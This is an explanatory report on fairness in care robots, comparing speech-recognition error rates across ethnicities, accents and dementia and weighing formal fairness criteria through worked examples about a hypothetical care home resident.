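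| Recogniser | White | Black | Asian | US accent | Indian accent | African accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (an older design) | 26.3 | 41.6 | 28.7 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 23.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 13.0 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

All nine speech recognition models had their highest error rate on Black speakers' speech. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model, made fewer errors on Black speakers' speech than any other model did, but still three times as many as it made on White speakers' speech. A Black resident would be better off with this model than with Wav2Vec2-large, which has a smaller relative gap because its error rates are high for everyone.

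A designer also needs to know which kind of background each figure in the table describes. Mrs Mehta belongs to a group that was among the best served in the first collection, Asian speakers, and to one that was among the worst served in the second, people with Indian accents. A designer who picked Whisper-large-v3 because it almost closes the gap between Black and White speakers would have a model that gets nearly one in five words wrong for people with Indian accents.

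Half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on Indian accents were words that nobody said. The model sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and sometimes produced plausible but wrong text. When one speaker read a sentence about growing sea monkeys, it wrote "go and see what happens". With US and Canadian accents, it added words at a rate of 1 per cent or less. The smaller Whisper-medium did better on Indian accents, with an error rate of 13.2 per cent, so upgrading to the larger version would make the service worse for these speakers.

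Background noise can widen gaps in speech recognition accuracy between accents that are small in a quiet room. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate on Indian accents rose from 7.8 to 11.3 per cent, while its rate on Canadian accents fell slightly. With Whisper-small, adding a silence a quarter as long as the recording roughly quadrupled errors on African accents and hardly affected those on Canadian accents, although longer silences did not widen the gap in this way. These findings are relevant to care homes, where televisions add background noise and many residents pause when they speak.

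A difference of a few percentage points in word error rate can make a large difference in how often a whole sentence is transcribed correctly. If errors were independent, a system would transcribe a five-word request correctly with probability (1 − *w*)⁵, where *w* is the word error rate. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, this gives 87 per cent for White speakers and 64 per cent for Black speakers. The real difference is probably smaller, because errors tend to cluster in a few bad recordings and a robot can often understand a sentence with one wrong word.

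Shrinking a speech recogniser so that it needs less computing power can also widen the gap between groups without anyone noticing. Kolluri and colleagues removed two of the 32 layers from the part of their system that processes sound. The average error rate improved slightly, from 21.6 to 21.1 per cent, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, the only significant rise for any group. After they removed eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. On a second set of recordings, of people with different accents, the average got worse from the first cut, so a developer would have had a warning. These results come from one training run per setting, but they are still a good reason for a robot maker to check error rates by group each time it changes the software.

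### Age and dementia

The tests above provide little evidence about people of care home age. In the collection that Ginjala and colleagues used for ethnicity, the oldest group was aged 46 to 65. Of all the age groups, Whisper-large-v3 did worst on this one and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B did best on it, so even the direction of an age gap can depend on the model.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) studied people more like those who use care robots. It tested two versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to a voice assistant, such as a request to turn on the bedroom light. After adjusting for age, gender, race and education, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for the 25 people with dementia than for those with normal cognition. The larger version of Whisper reduced this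 gap considerably. Whisper made no more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment than for those with normal cognition.

Loudness, pauses and voice quality predicted the errors, and people with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly than the others. The gap may be wider in a real care home, because Cohn and colleagues excluded people with severe impairment, some of whom could not read the commands aloud. Free conversation is also harder than reading. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), which contains German recordings of people doing cognitive tasks, three speech recognisers each made more errors for people with mild impairment than for those without impairment, and the most for people with dementia.

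A person can have both dementia and an accent that the speech recogniser handles badly. Cohn and colleagues' sample included seven Black and two Asian participants, far too few to show whether the two disadvantages add up, overlap or make each other worse.

### Faces and moods

The evidence on faces is older and less directly relevant. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. In 2019, Babak Taati and colleagues found that software for locating the eyes, mouth and other features was less accurate on older people with dementia than on those without it. Neither study tested emotion recognition, though a program that misplaces the mouth will probably also misread smiles.

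In emotion recognition, the clearest differences are by age. Besides the review that found the worst performance on older faces, one study of standard facial expression datasets found that models did better with people under 34. A robot that cares for older people and relies on such software therefore uses it on the age group for which it works least well.

### Evidence from robots

All the figures so far come from testing components on recordings or photographs. They show that a robot with these components could serve some groups worse, but they don't measure how much this would affect a resident's day.

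Cheong, Spitale and Gunes (2024), in *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching*, used data from employees of a technology company who had met a robot coach once a week for four weeks to do exercises such as recalling things they were grateful for. There were 26 participants in 2022 and 29 in 2023, some of whom had also taken part the year before. Two annotators judged five of the 2022 participants and four of the 2023 participants to be non-White, so the study concerns perceived race.

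The researchers trained models to predict whether a person would report high or low positive feelings after a session, based on her face and voice. They used two measures to compare the models' predictions for White and non-White participants. "Equal accuracy" is the difference between the groups' error rates, which should be close to 0. "Disparate impact" is the share of non-White participants predicted to report high positive feelings, divided by the same share for White participants, which should be close to 1.

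In the 2022 data, models that used only the face or only the voice had accuracy gaps of 1 to 7 percentage points by race, and disparate impact between 0.83 and 1.45. Cheong and colleagues then balanced the data by adding artificial examples, each blending data from two people in the same group. Disparate impact moved closer to 1 in all four of these models, but the accuracy gaps grew to between 17 and 26 points. Results were more mixed when the models combined face and voice. Cheong and colleagues conclude that their method generally made the models fairer, but this conclusion depends on the measure, and reporting only disparate impact would have hidden the wider accuracy gaps.

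The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion either way. The five non-White participants had four sessions each, about 20 in total, so a single wrong prediction changes their error rate by five percentage points. The models were also inaccurate. About 56 per cent of the 2022 sessions ended with high positive feelings, so always predicting "high" would have been more accurate than any of the four original single-source models. The predictions also had no effect on the coaching, because the 2022 robot followed the same script with everyone. The study shows how to look for bias in robot data, but not that any participant got worse coaching because of race.

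The closest evidence on failures in real conversation comes from Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*. They programmed Misty, a small toy-like robot, to lead activities such as completing proverbs and talking about famous places, and tested it with five people with dementia aged 76 to 89. Participants enjoyed the sessions, but the robot frequently failed to understand them. Two were Afro-Caribbean men and three were White European women, so any difference in how well the robot understood the two groups could have been due to ethnicity, accent, gender or stage of dementia.

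*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review, also reports lower recognition accuracy and occasional delays in field studies with older people. But no field study appears to have compared how well a care robot understands residents of different ethnicities or accents in the same home. Some difference is likely, given the size of the gaps on recordings.

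### What Black older adults said about voice assistants

Error rates also don't measure the effort people make to be understood. Earlier research found that some Black older adults change how they naturally speak when using a voice assistant. If the assistant then understands them, the system logs the exchange as a success.

*Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (Green, Polite and colleagues, 2025) reports what 26 Black Americans, with a mean age of about 70, thought of an assistant that would guide people through recovery after serious illness. The participants watched three videos in focus groups, and fifteen also discussed storyboards one to one. They did not use a working device, so the study shows what they expected and wanted from an assistant, not how well one served them.

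Most participants wanted the assistant to reflect Black culture, but they did not agree on how. One man suggested the comedian Redd Foxx as a model for the exercises, but another thought that was going too far. One woman objected to a white-sounding voice giving her instructions at home all day. Many also disliked the slight Spanish accent of the actress in the videos, and it made another participant visibly uncomfortable. The assistant in one video read from *Pride and Prejudice* during breathing exercises, and participants pointed out that none of the books on offer were by or about Black people.

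Participants also worried about safety and power. They asked who would be responsible if they hurt themselves following the assistant's advice, and where their data would go. One wondered whether cultural bias might affect how the assistant interpreted what she told it. Several said the assistant should ask permission before starting an activity. Participants also raised cost and poor internet connections, which can make the service worse for some people before a conversation begins. Most participants were well off and confident with computers, so people with less money or experience might put these problems first.

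### How poor hearing strengthens a stereotype

Stereotyping and poor recognition have different causes, but the second can make the first last longer. With the strong cultural profile described earlier, the robot needed eleven of Mrs Mehta's replies before its estimate that she would enjoy devotional songs fell below one half. That assumed it understood all eleven. If it understands a share *p* of her replies and ignores the others, it needs on average

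11 / *p*

exchanges. A robot that understands 90 per cent of replies needs about 12, and one that understands 60 per cent needs about 18. At two or three sessions a week, with one offer in each, that is roughly five weeks compared with seven.

The result is much worse if the robot fills the gaps with what it expects. Suppose it records every reply it misses as a yes, because the profile says she likes the songs. She really enjoys one in five, so the share of yeses in its records will be

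0.2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*

At 90 per cent understanding, this is 28 per cent, and the expected estimate falls below one half after the fourteenth offer. At 60 per cent understanding, it is 52 per cent, and the expected estimate never falls below one half. The dividing line is 62.5 per cent understanding. Two residents with the same tastes, the same profile and equally honest answers could therefore end up with robots that behave very differently, only because the software understands one of them better.

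### Remedies and their measured effects

Training a speech recognition model on the right speech can greatly reduce its errors. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89 per cent. The smaller Whisper Medium had a rate of 30 per cent after the researchers trained it further on Patois recordings from a collection of about 43 hours. They also estimated that doubling the amount of data cuts errors by about 17 per cent, and doubling the model's size cuts them by about 16 per cent. For a robot with a cheap processor, adding data is usually more practical than using a larger model.

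More training does not necessarily narrow a gap between groups if it isn't targeted at the group that needs it. When Kolluri and colleagues trained their full-size recogniser further on general English recordings, the average error rate fell from 21.6 to 17.7 per cent and every group benefited, but the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

A speech recogniser can also adapt to one person's voice as she speaks, without having to classify her. So far the gains are small. In *Decoding while Adapting* (2026), this method reduced the error rate on recordings of older people by 0.61 percentage points for English words (a relative reduction of 3 per cent) and 1.22 points for Cantonese characters (4.5 per cent). About a fifth of the English words were still wrong.

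Having the robot ask again when it misses a reply costs nothing to install. If it understands 60 per cent of replies and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, it will understand 84 per cent and need 13 exchanges instead of 18 to correct the wrong guess. In practice the second attempt is less likely to succeed, because software that misunderstands an accent once will probably do so again. The robot also has to detect that it missed something, and it doesn't when it transcribes a reply as a fluent sentence the user never said. And Mrs Mehta would have to repeat herself in four exchanges out of ten, compared with one in ten for a neighbour whom the robot understands 90 per cent of the time.

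*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends confirming any action that affects safety, offering a tablet as a fallback, and relying on short words such as "yes", "no" and "stop". These precautions are sensible, but a tablet is little use to someone who cannot see or read it well. Cohn and colleagues suggest giving people more time to answer and letting users or caregivers correct transcripts, but have not tested either idea. Human backup would catch many errors, but it would also take up staff time, which was already a problem in the Navel pilot, and let staff read private conversations.

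The maker has to test any remedy on enough people from each group, since a single home may have only two or three Gujarati speakers. Some members of the public agree. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the 22 participants in workshops on wellbeing robots asked for extensive testing on a diverse cross-section of people.

### Whether a separate mode would be inferior

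Several of these remedies could lead to a separate mode for one group of users. A robot might detect a Gujarati accent or an older person's voice and switch to slower speech, a different recogniser and yes-or-no questions. *A Framework for Adapting Human-Robot Interaction to Diverse User Groups* (2024) describes a robot that adapts to age in a similar way. Its software distinguished older voices from younger ones with 97.8 per cent accuracy on recordings, but its developers had not yet tried it with older users.

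The objection is that the special mode may be a worse service. A resident who gets only yes-or-no questions will have fewer misunderstandings but no real conversation, while her neighbour can chat about his childhood. The maker may improve the main speech recogniser every month and neglect the special one. Even after a large improvement, the Patois model made far more errors than current recognisers make on standard English. The robot may also put people in the wrong mode. Many Jamaicans switch between Patois and standard English, and someone who speaks standard English to a robot could do worse with a recogniser trained on Patois.

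A recogniser trained for a particular dialect can still be worth using despite these problems, since an error rate of 30 per cent is much better than one of 89 per cent. But the problems are a reason to let residents choose it and switch back, and to compare the service it gives with what everyone else gets. The robot needs no group label for simpler measures such as confirmation and extra time, because it can offer them to anyone it has just misunderstood twice, whether the cause is an accent, a stroke or noise from the television. Mrs Mehta would still need these measures more often than her neighbours, so the maker would have to keep improving the recogniser.

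## Fairness criteria for a robot that treats users differently on purpose

A common test for bias is to change only the person's ethnicity in a system's input and check whether the output changes. If it does, the system fails. A robot with a cultural profile fails this test by design. If a nurse changed "Gujarati" to "English" on Mrs Mehta's form, the robot would greet her differently and offer her different songs. A robot that treated every user as English would pass the test.

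Most fairness tests for language models share this assumption. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. A model's "difference awareness" is the share of the first half that it gets right. Its "contextual awareness" is

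correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none)

A care home could test its robot in the same way, with 100 situations in which culture should matter, such as suggesting a festival meal, and 100 in which it should not, such as deciding how often to ask whether a resident is lonely. If the robot makes the right distinction in 70 of the first hundred, treats the groups alike in the other 30, and makes a distinction in 40 of the second hundred, it scores 0.70 for difference awareness. It scores 0.64 for contextual awareness, because 70 of the 110 distinctions it made were right.

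Two models that scored 0.95 or more on older fairness tests rarely got above 0.75 on either measure. When Wang and colleagues added prompts telling models to be unbiased, difference awareness usually fell. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to make distinctions where they shouldn't. These models date from 2024, but weak models are only part of the problem. Somebody also has to decide when a difference in treatment is fair, and the formal criteria give conflicting answers.

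### Same behaviour for everyone

Let *G* be a user's background, *X* everything else the robot knows about her, and *R* what the robot does. The strictest rule of equal treatment, demographic parity, requires that

P(*R* = *r* | *G* = *a*) = P(*R* = *r* | *G* = *b*)

for every action *r* and any two backgrounds *a* and *b*. The robot would have to play devotional songs equally often to Gujarati and English residents. This rules out a cultural profile. It also rules out a robot that knows nobody's background and simply plays what people ask for, if more Gujarati residents ask for devotional songs. Londoño and colleagues point out that a robot's parity score would suffer if it gave a disabled user the personalised help she needed.

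Parity can also hold while individuals are treated absurdly, as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues objected in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). If three in ten members of each group like devotional songs, a robot that plays such songs to that share of each group satisfies parity, even if everyone it picks in one group hates them.

A weaker rule, "fairness through unawareness", keeps background out of the robot's input, so that *R* depends on *X* alone. The robot is then allowed to learn from Mrs Mehta's own answers but not to start from a profile. The rule leaves clues to her background in *X*, such as her name and accent, and does not correct a speech recogniser that mishears that accent.

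### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. In symbols,

P(*R*[*G* ← *b*] = *r* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*R*[*G* ← *a*] = *r* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*)

where *R*[*G* ← *b*] is what the robot would have done if her background had been *b*.

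Calculating this means changing her background and everything it caused. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for what affects what. The analyst first uses the facts about the real person to estimate her hidden traits, the ones her background did not cause. He then changes the background in the model and finally works out how everything that depends on it would change, including what the robot would do. In Mrs Mehta's case, her first language, her accent and the songs her mother sang would all change, and she might never have moved to Leicester. A fondness for loud music would stay if her upbringing had nothing to do with it.

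Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it never uses race. Leaving race out causes this unfairness, because an insurer that includes race in a linear model can separate the two reasons for owning a red car and charge only for aggression.

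Similarly, a care robot that takes a long pause before an answer as a sign of boredom will cut conversations short with residents who pause because they are speaking their second language. A robot that knows a resident's first language can allow for this. In this case, counterfactual fairness permits the robot to use the resident's background and may even require it.

Counterfactual fairness can count it as unfair for a robot to play a song that a resident requests. Someone who grew up with devotional songs and asks for one might not have asked if she had a different background, so a robot that grants her request behaves differently from how it would have behaved in that case. The straightforward way to satisfy the criterion, as Kusner and colleagues show, is to use only information that a person's background did not cause, which could exclude her request. The criterion suits insurance and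 policing, two of their examples, where people should not be penalised for how society has treated those who share their background, but in a care home a resident's upbringing is a large part of what the robot should respond to.

One fix is to allow some causal paths and forbid others, and Kusner and colleagues mention versions of this. The designer could accept the path from Mrs Mehta's upbringing through her stated tastes to the robot's choice, but reject the path through the label on her form. Another is to ask whether the robot would have served her equally well if she had been English, rather than whether it would have behaved the same way. It could then play different songs in the two cases, as long as she liked them equally.

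Both repairs are hard to apply in practice, because nobody can test how the robot would have treated Mrs Mehta if she had been English. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the analyst first has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Someone also has to know the person's real background, but care home forms are often incomplete. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a simple score, the share of people whose result would change with their demographic details, but warns that neither this score nor the usual group measures can be applied directly when those details are incomplete.

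Researchers also disagree about how much the causal reasoning in counterfactual fairness adds. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change to an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity makes it satisfy both. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. A designer of care robots doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both criteria, in their usual forms, would stop the robot from playing different music to groups with different tastes.

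### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues' own proposal was to treat similar people similarly. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure, from 0 to 1, how much two residents differ in ways that matter for the task, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities with which the robot picks each action for resident *x*. Then the robot is fair if, for every pair of residents,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If Mrs Mehta and her neighbour Mr Clarke have nearly the same taste in music, *d* might be 0.1. A robot that offers devotional songs with a probability of 0.7 to her and 0.1 to him then breaks the rule, because its behaviour differs by 0.6.

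Individual fairness requires a robot to treat similar users similarly, which still lets it adapt to users who really differ. Dwork and colleagues proved that this condition guarantees equal treatment of two groups on average only if the groups are close on the chosen measure of similarity. If they are far apart, a robot can be fair to every pair of individuals and still fail demographic parity.

Whether a robot meets this criterion depends on *d*. The profile robot is unfair to Mrs Mehta if *d* counts only musical taste, but it may pass if *d* also counts where people were born. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks how anyone could come up with such a measure, and mentions bringing in a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests having a panel of experts score a small sample of pairs, which gives a weaker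 guarantee. A sample would be necessary, since a home with 100 residents has 4,950 pairs. The experts on musical taste would presumably be the residents and their families.

The criterion is little help during the cold start, because the robot does not yet know whom Mrs Mehta resembles. The criterion also sets no minimum standard, so a robot that gives every resident the same dull interaction would satisfy it.

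### Equal error rates

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro compared a system's decisions with what turns out to be correct. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), they define "equalized odds" as

P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *a*) = P(*R* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

For a care robot, *R* = 1 could mean that it offers a devotional song and *Y* = 1 that the resident would like one. The robot must then make the offer to the same share of each group among residents who would like the song, and also among those who would not. It may make more offers to one group than to the other, as long as the difference comes from what the members want.

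A cultural profile can break this rule completely while being right most of the time. In a hypothetical home with 80 residents in group A and 20 in group B, 5 members of A and 15 members of B like devotional songs. A robot that offers the songs to everyone in B and no one in A is right about 90 of the 100 residents. But it reaches everyone in B who likes the songs and bothers everyone in B who dislikes them, while doing neither to anyone in A, so both differences between the groups are as large as possible.

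A looser version, equal opportunity, applies only to the people who want something. It is probably the better rule for requests for water or help, where missing a request is much worse than making an unnecessary offer. Londoño and colleagues warn that a system can meet it and still produce many false positives, which here would mean a robot that keeps asking people whether they are thirsty.

Equal error rates can also conflict with another reasonable goal, that an offer should be equally likely to be welcome whoever receives it. Suppose the robot in the invented home improves and now offers the songs to 80 per cent of those who want them and 20 per cent of those who don't, in both groups. In B it makes 13 offers, 12 of them welcome. In A it makes 19 offers, 4 of them welcome, because many more people there don't want the songs. Kusner and colleagues cite proofs that such conflicts are unavoidable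 when the outcome is linked to group membership and the predictions are imperfect.

All these figures require knowing *Y*, what the residents really want. The robot's log is a poor guide to *Y* because some answers are merely polite and others are misheard. Error rates could therefore look equal across groups in the log when the true rates are very unequal.

### Three robots in one home

The remaining formal criteria compare service quality, *Q*, and leave the robot free to behave however it likes. Equal average quality requires that the mean of *Q* be the same in each group, so it aims for a group gap of zero. A criterion that favours the worst-off instead picks the robot for which

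the lowest average *Q* in any subgroup

is highest. Wang and colleagues suggest the philosopher John Rawls as a guide to when groups should get different treatment. He held that inequalities should work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

These two criteria can favour different robots. Suppose the same invented home, with 80 residents in one group and 20 in group B, can choose between three robots. A uniform robot behaves the same way with everyone. A profile robot starts from a cultural profile that fits 15 members of group B but not the other 5. A third robot uses no profile and learns only from each individual. The table shows the share of exchanges that succeed with each robot, on the assumption that the uniform robot does equally well with both parts of group B.

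| | Uniform robot | Profile robot | Robot that only learns individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (80 residents) | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Group B (20 residents) | 60% | 74% | 70% |
| Members of B who fit the profile (15) | 60% | 84% | 71% |
| Members of B who do not (5) | 60% | 44% | 67% |
| All 100 residents | 76% | 80.4% | 78% |
| Group gap (percentage points) | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Worst-off subgroup | 60% | 44% | 67% |

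The profile robot has the highest average and the smallest gap between groups. It would look like the best choice if a report gave only those two figures. But the five residents who don't fit the profile fail to get what they want in more than half of their exchanges with it, and their success rate is 16 percentage points lower than with the uniform robot. The robot that learns individually does best for the worst-off subgroup and leaves nobody worse off than the uniform robot does.

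Londoño and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that accepts a difference between groups if the lower group's rate is at least 80 per cent of the higher one's. The uniform robot fails at 75 per cent (60/80), while the profile robot passes at 90 per cent (74/82). Within group B, however, the success rate for residents who don't fit the profile is only 52 per cent of the rate for those who do.

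The overall average is not very sensitive to people who don't fit their group's profile. If the success rates stayed the same, the profile robot would still have the higher average even if 11 of the 20 members of B did not fit. But it would no longer have the smaller gap between groups once 7 of them did not fit.

Someone who cares about averages could reply that the profile robot helps 95 people and harms 5. Compared with individual learning, the 95 gain 355 points in total (2 each for group A and 13 each for the 15 who fit), while the 5 lose 115 (23 each). Preferring individual learning on balance means counting each point lost by the 5 as worth a little more than three points gained by the others. That weight seems high for film suggestions but modest for a request to go to the toilet, so the choice of criterion can reasonably depend on what the robot is doing.

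The designer may not have to choose one robot for everybody. If the five users could be switched to individual learning while everyone else kept the profile, the average would rise to 81.6 per cent and the lowest subgroup would be at 67 per cent. But someone has to identify those five first, and if only four of them complain, the fifth stays at 44 per cent.

If equal average quality is the only aim, an engineer can also meet it by making the robot worse for one group. For example, the engineer could close the uniform robot's gap of 20 points by lowering its success rate with group A to 60 per cent, the other group's rate. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that it takes something valuable from one group without improving anything for the other. The rule for the worst-off gives no reason to do this, because the lowest score would stay at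 60. The weakness of that rule is that only the lowest score counts. If one resident's dementia is so advanced that no robot can do much for her, the rule would favour a robot that helps her very slightly over one that helps the other 99 residents a great deal.

How an auditor chooses subgroups also matters. If he groups the residents with the lowest scores, the robot can seem to serve them worse purely by chance. If all 20 members of B had a true success rate of 70 per cent and he recorded 25 exchanges with each, the five lowest scorers would still average about 59 per cent. He needs either to define the subgroup in advance, such as people who left their family's religion, or to measure the same residents again.

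### The same pattern in clinical data

The three robots are invented, but medical prediction software shows the same pattern. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, once without and once with their age group and sex. Adding this information reduced the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30. The model had a single adjustment for sex and another for age, so it could not capture how the two interact. A cultural profile with separate entries for "Indian" and "over 80" could fail in the same way.

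Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for the fair use of group information, and each can be checked by comparing error rates:

1. Every group does at least as well with its own version of the model as with a version that has no group information.
2. Every group does at least as well with its own version as it would with any other group's.

A model that breaks either condition gives people a reason to hide or misreport their group. In four of six clinical datasets, a standard model that used age or other group details made significantly more errors for at least one group than a version without those details, or another group's version, would have made. No single training method prevented this in every case, and the researchers conclude that checking for it is the most reliable protection.

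The two conditions suit care robots well because they allow adaptation, require proof that it helps, and avoid levelling down. But they apply to the groups people report. With A and B as the only groups, the profile robot in the table satisfies the first condition, since 82 is more than 80 and 74 is more than 60. It fails only when the auditor checks the five misfits separately. Mrs Mehta would be one of them, and she might get better service if her nephew left the religion box blank.

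### Procedural and perceived fairness

Two robots with identical scores can still differ in how fairly they treat people. Procedural fairness concerns how a robot arrives at its behaviour, for example whether a resident can find out, refuse and correct the robot's assumptions about her. This criterion permits any adaptation that meets these conditions. An auditor could measure part of it by counting how many attempts residents in each group need before a correction takes effect.

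Involving users in this way has drawbacks. Andriella and colleagues note that users' feedback can be contradictory and change over time, and that it isn't clear whether users lose interest in giving it. A good procedure can also produce bad results. Everyone may have the same right to correct the robot by voice, but that right is less useful to someone whose voice the robot often mishears.

Perceived fairness is how fair users think their treatment is, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Londoño and colleagues report a study in which people judged a technically efficient service robot unfair when the way it distributed resources left them worse off. People can also judge a biased robot fair, as the students in Hitron and colleagues' study did. Questionnaires can therefore reveal resentment that a success rate does not show, but a good questionnaire score does not prove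 that a robot is fair.

Lawyers add further meanings of fairness. In *Exploring fairness in service robotics*, Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) identify four parts: legal certainty, preventing bias and discrimination, protecting users from exploitation, and transparency with accountability. They observe that a computer scientist, a sociologist and a lawyer may mean different things by "fairness". They also mention that a robot may be unfair because its design ignores culture, which is nearly the opposite of what the usual bias test assumes.

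### Algorithms that enforce fairness

Engineers can build a fairness criterion into a robot at three stages. They can change its training data, for instance by adding examples from a neglected group. They can add a penalty for unfairness during training. Or they can correct the robot once it is in use by collecting its experiences, checking whether its behaviour clusters by age or race, and retraining it.

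Londoño and colleagues surveyed fairness methods in 2022 and found many in machine learning but few that anyone had tried on robots. They found no agreed definition or measure of fairness for robots that learn, and judged that no single measure could work across all cultures and social situations. Most measures are easy to interpret when the goal is equal accuracy for every group, but many robots have other goals, and human experts may then have to interpret the measures. Robot datasets often lack labels for race or age, so researchers cannot tell which groups are missing. Balancing the data is not enough, because the trained models can still pick up race and gender.

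Readers should check the survey's formulas before using them. Its false negative rate has the wrong denominator, and it describes demographic parity as equal true positive rates, which is the definition of equal opportunity.

*Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to penalise unfairness in robots. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns from rewards, to train a simulated robot that served restaurant customers of different races, ages and abilities. They measured how often the robot ignored customers, responded to them late, stopped at an unsuitable distance or came dangerously close, and compared each group's rates with those for other people. Twenty-four volunteers judged examples of the robot's behaviour, and a program trained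 on data based on their answers halved the robot's reward whenever it detected bias.

The average of the four gaps fell from 0.104 to 0.082 with one learning method and from 0.093 to 0.066 with another. With the first method, the gap in dangerous closeness nearly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.147, but the average still fell because the other three gaps shrank.

The reward has two faults that matter more for care robots. As Zhu and colleagues write it, it depends only on the gaps between groups, so a robot that ignored every customer would receive the maximum reward. It also treats one to one and a half metres as the right distance for everyone. CARESSES deliberately varied its robot's distance by culture, and training the robot with this reward could have removed that variation.

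### Privacy as a route to fairness

A robot cannot discriminate directly on the basis of something it doesn't know. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, turn this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They start with two measures of how unequally a robot's decisions benefit or burden people. Local unfairness is

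the largest value of log( E[*Q* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*] / E[*Q* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *b*] )

over all situations *x* and all pairs of backgrounds, where E is the average and *Q* can be any benefit or cost. Global unfairness is the same without *X*, so it compares the groups' averages over all situations. Both are zero when the groups fare equally.

Comparing global and local unfairness can reveal differences that an average hides. A robot might succeed in 90 per cent of conversations and 60 per cent of reminders with group A, but 60 per cent of conversations and 90 per cent of reminders with group B. If both tasks are equally common, each group averages 75 per cent, so global unfairness is zero, while local unfairness is log(90/60), or 0.41. The local measure would still miss the five misfits in the invented home unless *X* included what set them apart.

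To reduce unfairness, Liu and colleagues scramble the sensitive information before the robot sees it. The amount of scrambling is given by a number *ε*. No label may be more than e^*ε* times as likely to come from a person of one background as from a person of another. If the robot sees the true one of two labels 70 per cent of the time, e^*ε* is 70/30 and *ε* is 0.85. If it sees a coin toss, *ε* is zero. In the simplest form of their result, and provided that background is independent of everything else the robot knows,

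local unfairness ≤ *ε* + log(1 + *s*/*q*)

where *s* is the most that the value of the same behaviour can differ between backgrounds, and *q* is the lowest average quality that anyone gets.

A simulation tested the idea by having a robot take a confidential document about leave to one of two members of staff, Tom (25, Asian) or Mary (55, American), whose offices were equally far away. In 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently picked Mary, which would give her all of the extra work. Scrambling the names, ages and races made the split more even. This was almost inevitable, since full scrambling removes the information that distinguishes the two people. The test also varied age, sex and race together, so it can't show which of them the models responded to.

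The method suits this task because a delivery is the same burden for Tom as for Mary, so *s* is zero and perfect privacy gives perfect fairness. The method suits a culturally adaptive robot much less well, because the same song or greeting is worth more to some people than to others. The uniform robot in the invented home has perfect privacy, as it uses no information about anyone's background. But its success rates of 80 and 60 per cent give a global unfairness of log(80/60), or 0.29, the highest of the three robots. The formula's upper limit is also 0.29 when *ε* = 0, *s* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.6.

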